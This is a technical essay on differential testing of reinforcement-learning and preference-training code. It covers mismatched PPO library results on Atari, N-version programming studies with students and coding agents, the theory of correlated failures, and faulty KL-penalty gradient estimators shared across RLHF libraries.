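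The error was more than 200,000 times as large as the remaining rounding difference and was visible without training a language model. The fix also added permanent tests that compare offloaded and ordinary training, including one intended to catch the same error if it returns.

### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Testing whole training runs takes much more computation. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, used about 10,000 GPU hours on such tests to find out whether researchers can swap one implementation of an algorithm for another. They found 23 papers in which researchers had done so, 16 of them from two leading machine learning conferences in 2023.

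The main experiment compared five implementations of PPO: OpenAI's original, in the Baselines library, and those in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Each trained agents on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game and the same settings as far as the libraries allowed. The agents were small networks that chose moves, and the training involved no language model, reward model or KL penalty toward a reference model.

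Rewards differ greatly between games, so Hundal and colleagues put them on a common scale:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{agent's mean reward}-\text{reward from random play}}{\text{human reward}-\text{reward from random play}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1. The researchers called a run superhuman if it scored above 1, based on the agent's mean reward over its last 100 episodes, because reward varies too much between single episodes.

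### Comparing training runs that are random

To allow for the variation between seeds, Hundal and colleagues used a stratified bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from the implementation's five runs. The draw is with replacement, so one run can appear twice and another not at all.
2. Combine the draws from all 56 games, which gives 280 scores, and calculate a summary such as the share that are superhuman.
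3. Repeat this many times and record the summary each time.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these values as the confidence interval.

"Stratified" means that scores are drawn separately within each game. Every sample therefore contains five scores from each game, and can't score higher merely because it includes more easy games. The method gives usable intervals with only five runs per game because the summary is based on 280 runs.

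One summary was the probability that implementation $X$ beats implementation $Y$ on a randomly chosen game:

$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{W_m+\tfrac12 T_m}{N^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of games and $N$ is the number of runs each implementation had per game. Matching every run of $X$ with every run of $Y$ gives $N^2$ pairings per game. On game $m$, $X$ scored higher in $W_m$ pairings and tied in $T_m$. For example, if $X$ scored 10 and 20 on a game and $Y$ scored 5 and 15, $X$ wins three of the four pairings, which gives 0.75.

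Hundal and colleagues counted $X$ as better if the whole interval was above 0.5 and its upper end was above 0.75. The last condition is lenient, because an interval from 0.52 to 0.76 would pass even though its midpoint is only 0.64.

### Two weak implementations and nine disputed games

Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15 percent. This difference is far larger than the variation between runs.

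The comparison showed that something was wrong in the Tianshou and RLlib cases, but it did not establish an error in either library's PPO code. Tianshou's developers traced the problem to a misleading code example in their repository, which other users might also have followed. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the paper appeared, and Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have configured RLlib incorrectly.

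Across all 56 games, the three stronger implementations performed about equally well, but they differed significantly in nine games when the researchers tested each game separately. The researchers used analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ by more than the variation within each group would explain.

Part of the cause was a time limit. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ended an episode after 108,000 frames, the default in the package that supplied their games. Baselines used an older package with a higher default. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in Baselines, three of the nine differences were no longer significant. These are the mean rewards for those three games and for one that remained different:

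| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The limit was an unstated default in a package outside the PPO code, and in this case the original implementation was the one that differed from the others. Reading the three PPO loss functions side by side would not have revealed the limit.

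Two other differences in the code did not cause the gaps between implementations. The libraries limited large gradients with different functions, and only Baselines averaged gradients over several processes. The researchers switched off each feature in turn and repeated the training, but the gaps remained. After seeing the results, the Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL developers found two more differences, in how the code handled timeouts and clipped value estimates, which might explain the gaps in some of the six remaining games.

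Some of those six differences may be due to chance. With 56 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would come out significant even if the implementations were identical. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.09 percent. By that standard, four of the original nine games differed, and only Chopper Command still did after the researchers aligned the frame limit.

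Hundal and colleagues point out that a popular five-game selection, meant to represent the full set with less computation, would have missed the differences in six of the nine games. Similarly, a small test of preference-training code can miss errors that appear only on certain prompts or batches.

### Conclusions that changed with the library

In a 2017 study, Riashat Islam and colleagues used the DDPG algorithm to train a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run, and recommended settings for the algorithm. Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of this study, using the same settings with the DDPG code from Stable Baselines3.

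| Setting | Best value in the 2017 study | Result with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 units | Tied with 100 and 100 units |
| Reward scale | 1 | No clear winner |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |

They describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, though in both cases a clear winner became a tie, which is weaker than a reversal. With five runs per setting, the test may also have been too small to detect a real advantage. They compared their results with the published ones and did not rerun the original code, so they can't separate the library's effect from chance or from other changes since 2017. The result is still a good reason to distrust a recommendation tested in only one library.

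Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks*, also got different results from the same algorithm in different libraries. They attribute much of this to the settings each library offers. Because they wanted to choose a library for a task, they had less reason to align every setting, so the differences they found are weaker evidence of errors.

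A difference may remain in the code after it is found. Hundal and colleagues reported a problem with another RLlib algorithm, SAC, and RLlib's developers confirmed an inconsistency, but it was still present about a year after the researchers first found it.

### Relevance to preference training

Neither Limozin and colleagues nor Hundal and colleagues compared a DPO, PPO or GRPO loss for language models across several libraries. Limozin and colleagues used GRPO, but ran all of it in verl. Their finding about DeepSpeed still applies to preference training, because the optimizer handles gradients the same way whichever loss produced them. A DPO run with the affected version and settings would have lost the same micro-batches. Such settings are also attractive for DPO because each example has two responses and the reference model may take up memory as well. The effect on a DPO model is harder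 to estimate, because the measured drop of 5.7 points comes from supervised fine-tuning on long math solutions.

The PPO results transfer less directly to RLHF code. The game-playing implementations share the clipped loss, advantages and value function with RLHF code, but they have no chat template, response mask or separate rollout engine, where many of the silent errors in language-model training occur. A frame limit has no exact counterpart in DPO, although the maximum response length in GRPO is similar because it also determines when an attempt ends.

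These studies also don't measure what share of errors a comparison finds. They count the errors found, and nobody knows how many remained in the same code. Researchers are also more likely to publish a comparison that found something than one that found nothing. TTrace detected all 11 known errors, which is closer to a detection rate, but it compared two ways of running the same framework. For preference training, one could insert known errors, such as a shifted mask or a wrong sign, into one library's DPO or GRPO code and count how many a comparison with a second library exposes. That would measure how well the method finds errors that only one library has.

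## Whether separately written programs fail independently

The third premise assumes that different libraries don't contain the same error. Inserting known errors into one library would not show how often they do. The best evidence comes from experiments in N-version programming, in which researchers had many people, and more recently many AI agents, write the same program separately, then counted how often the versions failed on the same input.

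### The conjecture of 1977

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. They conjectured that programmers who work separately would seldom make the same mistake, so a vote among their programs would usually give the right output. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote a 1985 paper in which Avizienis still called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the method. Knight and Leveson object that nobody could test the conjecture in that form, because it did not specify how low the "low probability" of similar errors would be.

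Some engineers made the more exact assumption that versions fail independently. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and do so independently, both fail on only one input in a million. Testing this assumption means counting coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not they give the same wrong output.

The same assumption supported an early form of differential testing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a common argument of the time that a company could write two versions of a safety-critical program, run both on many tests, and accept the output whenever they agreed. Researchers in two earlier experiments had worked this way, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both versions made.

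### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

For their own experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an object on radar. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false values.

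The students worked alone, in Pascal, from a specification that the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and a function that compared real numbers at limited precision, which kept most rounding differences from looking like failures.

A version entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each version had its own set of tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared them with a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the 28th program's.

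The versions were reliable. On average, a version failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. The original table lists 21 versions that failed at least once, which leaves six that never did. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) instead gives the number that failed as 24.

If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

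$$P_{\mathrm{more}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the probability that no version fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 coincident failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations more than predicted:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
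|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs.

### What the students got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Carelessness caused some of the unshared faults. One programmer wrote `y[i]` where the formula needed `y[j]`, and that program failed 1,297 times.

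The shared faults were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but near a boundary the limited precision can change the result. This fault made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Comparing the four versions would therefore have exposed the fault on nearly every input where it caused a failure.

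More than one student also mishandled three points on a straight line. The angle at the middle point is 180 degrees and the angle at either end is 0, but they forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one version failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37 of those inputs. The two might have agreed on a wrong output for those 37, but they would have differed on the other 194. Comparing two programs can therefore reveal a mistake they share, because the surrounding code determines when the mistake affects the output.

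Similar training doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved versions from both universities. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several of them.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment in a series of papers. They called the student programmers' work casual programming, said that 200 tests were too few, and expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in their reply that the programmers had done their own testing first and that the 200 tests were used only to decide which versions to admit. They added that their versions failed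 at an average rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in one of Kelly's experiments, but conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

A better process might still produce fewer shared faults, but the critics had no experiment that compared two processes on the same program, and the little evidence available was against them. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found in 1988 that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, plausibly because people who design tests can overlook the same cases as the programmers.

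The critics also cited their own study, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The later paper *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) develops this point. The six-language study reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence, so it couldn't contradict Knight and Leveson's result. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the teams less room to differ.

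A NASA project led by David Eckhardt, whose team included Kelly, tested independence again with 20 versions from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the resulting report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion they had.

The critics were right that the programs were small, at a few hundred lines each, and students wrote them. Knight and Leveson accept this limit and claim only that independence failed for this one problem. Their result shows that separate authorship doesn't guarantee independence, but not how often large training libraries share errors.

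Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions were wrong. Joseph objected that the system outputs a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority can't do its job either, which is right for an aircraft. But Joseph's distinction is the right one for differential testing, because two different wrong outputs would still alert the tester.

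### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programs written by people who never communicate can still be expected to fail on the same inputs. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average difficulty, $\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]$.

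Now suppose two people write programs without any contact. For a given input $x$, knowing that one program fails reveals nothing about the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)\cdot\theta(x)=\theta(x)^2$. The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this square. Because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(X)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

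The first term on the right is the value under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each causing half of all programs to fail, and no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is $0.01\times0.5=0.005$, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on $0.005^2=0.000025$ of inputs. They actually both fail on $0.01\times0.5^2=0.0025$ of inputs, which is 100 times as many. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second fails too rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

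The excess can also be small. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with each condition equally likely. Both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The excess depends on how much the difficulty varies, not on how high it is.

The variance can greatly change how many versions a voting system needs. Eckhardt and Lee took a made-up but plausible spread of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 0.0002, and calculated that a system would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at failure rates that low.

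Hard inputs alone can make programs fail together, so coincident failures don't prove that the programmers copied each other or learned from the same teacher. The theorem describes an average over all the programs people might write. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs or, like versions 8 and 20, overlap far more than average. The theorem is a reason to expect some overlap between the failures of two training libraries, but it doesn't determine how much.

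### Deliberately different methods

If difficulty depends on how people work, giving the teams different methods might reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$ for people who use method A, and $\theta_B(x)$ its difficulty for people who use method B. Then

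$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big)$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. For example, if method A has trouble only with 1 percent of inputs and method B only with a different 1 percent, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

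Negative covariance may be rare in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which the paper calls rather contrived. Even with a positive covariance, different methods should reduce the overlap, provided each is as reliable as the method it replaces. A second method that produces much worse programs can cancel the benefit.

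The strongest results of Littlewood and Miller concern systems that work as long as at least one version is right. For example, if five versions are written using three equally good methods, it is better to split them two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one. They found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, and Littlewood and colleagues note that diverse methods can make such a vote worse. A differential test is closer to the first kind of system, because one correct version is enough to produce a difference when the others are wrong.

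This is a reason to compare training programs that are built in different ways. For example, PyTorch and numbat, the separately written framework that Tran and Dang used, differ more in method than two preference-training libraries that both call PyTorch do.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, with 23 language models and three programming languages, Pascal, Python and Rust. They asked each of the 69 combinations to write one program from the original specification. Forty-eight passed a screen of 200 tests. Of the rest, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output.

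The researchers then ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own Python program. Twenty-seven versions never failed, which is coincidentally also the number of versions written by students. The versions failed on 387.44 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 10,469.

Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected under independence. Comparing this with the tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment is misleading, because about 85 of the 115 expected cases come from pairing the worst version with the others. Within each language the excess was much larger, at 17 times the prediction for Python and 155 times for Pascal.

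Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle containing them. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circumcircle has a radius of 5.05. If the given radius is 2, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

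This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems. Among pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems. Changing the language or the agent system was therefore a poor safeguard against shared failures, although none of the admitted Codex versions failed.

Ron and colleagues partly blame the failures on weaknesses in the specification. This is unconvincing for the circle, because it is clear what it means for points to fit inside a circle. It is more convincing for a smaller group of failures that involved angles. Some versions compared an angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees, and others compared the complementary angle with a threshold just above it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but their results can differ under the limited-precision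 comparison function. The versions that used the complementary angle were counted as wrong only because the researchers' program used the other method.

The study covers one small problem, with one program from each combination. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have been trained on discussions of it. That might have helped them avoid mistakes or led several of them to make the same mistake.

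### Voting compared with detection

A vote among three versions gives the wrong output, or none, when at least two are wrong. A comparison misses the error only when all three are wrong and give the same output. In the example where 1 percent of inputs are hard and half of all programmers get each hard input wrong, at least two of three versions fail on half of the hard inputs. The vote therefore fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs, the same rate as a single version. All three versions fail on one hard input in eight, so a comparison misses errors on at most 0.125 percent of all inputs.

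The counts published for both experiments are enough to repeat this calculation with real programs. For Knight and Leveson's versions, it needs only the table of coincident failures. For the agents' versions, Ron and colleagues' figures imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and that two others both failed on another 10. With this pattern, three-version votes would fail on 130.99 inputs on average, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would never fail, exactly as the paper reports.

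| Average number of inputs per million | Students' versions | Agents' versions |
|---|---|---|
| A single version is wrong | 702 | 387 |
| Both of two versions are wrong | 13 | 57 |
| At least two of three versions are wrong | 37 | 131 |
| All three versions are wrong | 1.1 | 20 |

Voting helped in both experiments despite the dependence. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions can therefore be a better investment than one exceptionally good version. To match an average vote among three of the students' versions, a single version would have to fail about 19 times less often than the average one. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this is hard to achieve because debugging tends to remove the faults that cause the most failures first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it prevents fewer failures.

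However, averages are a weak basis for choosing a particular system. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three versions in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Knight and Leveson also complain that almost nobody had checked whether spending the same money on testing would achieve more. That objection is weaker for differential testing of existing libraries, because other people have already paid to write them.

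Having several versions helped more with detecting failures than with outvoting them. For the students' versions, a vote among three failed on an average of 37 inputs per million, while a comparison of three could have missed failures on at most 1.1 per million. With only two versions, the second would have been right on an average of 98 percent of the inputs where the first failed. That average is inflated because one version caused half of all the failures, mostly by itself. A comparison of only versions 8 and 20 could have missed every failure of version 8.

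On inputs where one agent-written version failed, a second was also wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the students' versions. Agreement between agent-written programs is therefore weaker evidence of correctness, at least for this problem, even though the agents' versions failed less often on average.

### What the 27 failure-free versions mean for a tester

A comparison that includes a failure-free version shows a difference on every tested input where another version fails, even if the tester doesn't know which version is failure-free. Of the 17,296 groups of three, 15,966 (92 percent) include at least one of the 27 failure-free versions.

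The remaining 1,330 groups consist entirely of faulty versions, but most of the mistakes in some of these groups would still show. All three versions fail on the same input only in the 816 groups (4.7 percent) drawn entirely from the 18 versions that made the common mistake. A vote, by contrast, fails on at least one input in 5,452 groups (31.5 percent).

In the 4,636 groups that make up the difference, two versions are wrong on some input and the third is right. Comparing their outputs reveals a disagreement, but a tester who trusts the majority will blame the correct program.

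A comparison also needs an input that triggers the fault. The 18 versions failed on the same 419 of a million inputs, so 200 random inputs have only an 8 percent chance of including one. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 7,150. A tester who knows that circles are likely to cause trouble could do much better by choosing three points that lie almost on a line.

A failure-free version may still be incorrect. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a million tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 4.6 per million. The researchers also judged each version against their own program, so any mistake it shared with the 27 versions would have counted as a correct answer.

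### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether the pattern holds beyond a single problem. The researchers had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions, and collected 900 programs per problem. They excluded problems too easy or too hard to show useful differences, and discarded the 40.8 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

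For each pair of programs, one study compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, the expected number of shared failures is $4\times5/20=1$. On average, 65.9 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. For edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the figure was 71.8 percent.

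This calculation treats all tests within a category as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that variation in difficulty would produce some of the excess even if the models had nothing in common. The comparison between models is more informative. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, and this additional overlap must come from the models because all of them faced the same tests.

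Voting raised average reliability only slightly, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues define average reliability as the share of problems on which a program or a vote passes every test. Only about 68 percent of the programs they kept passed every test, so the 0.88 must come from a different weighting or a smaller set of tests. With three versions, voting achieved 43 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and with five it achieved 44 percent. When all the versions came from one model, the figures were 27 and 24 percent.

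The choice of model had the largest effect on whether programs failed together. The two least similar models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an overlap score of 0.80, where 0 means independence. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests. The programming language had a moderate effect and the prompt almost none, so asking a model for an unconventional solution was not a substitute for asking another model.

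Nogueira and colleagues also read failing programs and found that different patterns of failure often came from the same underlying fault. As with the students who forgot the 180-degree case, comparing two programs can expose such a fault on inputs where it affects only one of them.

With coding agents, it takes little effort to write a second implementation of a DPO or GRPO loss for a differential test. These results suggest using a different model from the one that wrote or revised the first. The test batches should include unusual cases, such as an empty response or a group in which all rewards are equal. But agreement on these cases deserves less trust than their difficulty suggests, because separately written programs are most likely to be wrong together on such inputs.

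## Errors that several libraries share

The students and coding agents in these experiments wrote their programs separately. Developers of preference-training libraries, however, read the same papers, copy the same pseudocode and build on the same packages, so they can come to share mistakes in ways that Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't cover. At least two mistakes have spread this way, one in the gradient of the KL penalty and the other in how losses are averaged over micro-batches.

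### Two estimates of the KL divergence

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over every response the policy could write, which is far too many to compute. Training code therefore estimates it from the tokens that the policy generated. For a token $y$, the two most common estimates are

$$K1=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},\qquad K3=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

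The names K1 and K3 come from a blog post by John Schulman. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, they equal the true divergence. K3 is K1 plus the term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1$, which averages to zero.

The extra term usually reduces the noise. A divergence is never negative, and neither is K3, but K1 can be negative for a single token. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart, the true divergence is 0.005. Single estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.1 with K1 and about 0.007 with K3.

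K3 is therefore a good way to measure a small divergence. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. PPO code subtracts K1 from the reward as a plain number, so no gradient flows through it. GRPO code adds K3 to the loss and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation.

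### The gradient for a single token

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability $p$ of 0.8, and the reference model gives it 0.5. If $z$ is A's logit and B's is fixed at 0, then $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the exact gradient of the divergence is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\left[p\log\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}\right]=p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.16\times\log 4\approx 0.222$$

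A positive gradient means that an update lowers $z$ and moves $p$ back toward 0.5, as a KL penalty should. The training code doesn't have this formula and works from one generated token at a time:

| | Policy generates A (80%) | Policy generates B (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Value of K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Derivative of K1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
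| Derivative of K3 | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| K1 times the derivative of the log-probability | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |

Both estimates average to the true divergence, 0.193, but neither derivative averages to the true gradient, 0.222. With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With K3 in the loss, the derivative averages to 0.3, which is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, as the last row shows.

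The derivatives go wrong because the weights affect the average in two ways. They change the estimate for each token, and they change how often the policy generates each token. The full gradient of an estimate $k$ has a part for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

Automatic differentiation of the loss gives only the first part, because it treats the generated token as fixed data. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second. For K1 the two parts are 0 and 0.222, so it belongs in the reward. For K3 they are 0.3 and −0.078, so neither placement is right by itself, and putting K3 in the reward would push this policy away from the reference model.

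A third estimate, K2, is half the square of K1. It is biased, with an average of 0.172 in this example, but its derivative averages to the correct 0.222. An estimate that measures the divergence poorly can therefore still be right for training.

### The objective that K3 in the loss pursues

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive these results and argue that K3 in the loss restrains the policy only by accident. Multiplying the extra term in K3 by any number $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, but the gradient in the loss becomes $\lambda$ times that of the reversed divergence ($0.3\lambda$ in the example). Doubling the term to reduce noise would therefore double the strength of the penalty without changing $\beta$, and leaving it out would remove the penalty.

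The intended and reversed divergences are both zero when the policy equals the reference model, but they lead to different policies when there is also a reward to maximize. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective with the intended divergence gives the worse answer a probability of about 0.005 percent. The optimal policy under the reversed divergence, calculated with Tang and Munos's formula, gives it 4.8 percent, about a thousand times as much.

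Papers on this subject are easy to misread because they use the same names for opposite directions of the KL divergence. Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ the reverse KL, while others call it the forward KL and use "reverse" for the divergence in the RLHF objective.

### The effect of a token on later tokens

A response has many tokens, and the choice of one affects how far the policy and the reference model diverge on those that follow. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the policy's log-probability for token $t$, and let $d_s$ be the value of K1 for token $s$. Tang and Munos show that the gradient of the divergence over a whole response is

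$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{s\ge t}g_t\,d_s\Big]$$

Code that applies a separate KL loss to each token leaves out every term with $s>t$, even if it uses the right gradient for a single token.

For example, suppose the policy and the reference model both choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A they agree on the rest of the response, and after B they diverge by 2 in total. The expected divergence is 1, and making A more likely would lower it. The exact gradient with respect to A's logit is $0.25\times(0-2)=-0.5$, so an update should raise that logit. A token-by-token loss gives a gradient of 0 instead, because the two models don't diverge at the first token.

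Putting K1 in the reward retains these terms, provided that each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens. One proposed repair is to put K2 in the loss instead. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this has the same expected gradient as K1 in the reward when the policy generates its own training data, but the proof treats the entire response as one action. If code computes K2 separately for each token, the later terms are missing again. A tester who compares the two methods on real responses should therefore expect a difference even if neither program has a bug.

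### The libraries and papers affected

Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, another open-source training library, along with the pseudocode in the GRPO paper. They also name later papers that borrowed the design, including the Dr. GRPO paper, whose researchers had found two other faults in the same loss. Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public libraries, and cite TRL, verl and OpenRLHF.

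Two libraries that both differentiate K3 return the same gradient, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Comparing K3 in the loss with K1 in the reward does show a difference, but a tester would probably mistake it for a deliberate difference between GRPO and PPO. On the first update there may be no difference, because the policy still equals the reference model and both the correct gradient and the K3 gradient are zero.

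Current settings make the fault easier to avoid, but users still have to know about it. TRL's GRPO trainer leaves the KL term off by default, but anyone who raises $\beta$ brings it back and should check how the installed version computes its gradient. Prime-RL, a library for asynchronous training, seems to have removed its KL loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in three other libraries. Users have to request it in verl and SkyRL, while in OpenRLHF they select K1 and leave the separate KL loss off.

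Libraries can also share a mistake when they make several updates on one batch. After the first update, the responses come from slightly older weights, so the code should reweight the KL term by the ratio of current to old probabilities. PPO automatically applies this ratio to anything in the reward. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the KL term in the loss commonly omit the ratio.

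Multiplying K3 by this ratio can repair both faults for a single token, as Shah and colleagues note with credit to earlier work. On the first update the ratio is 1, but its derivative isn't zero and supplies the missing part of the gradient. In the example, token A contributes $0.075+0.019=0.094$ and token B $1.2-0.467=0.733$, matching the last row of the table. The repair is fragile because replacing the ratio with the number 1, its value on the first update, leaves the loss value unchanged on that update but makes the gradient wrong again. The GRPO error that Bajaj describes was in a correction of this kind.

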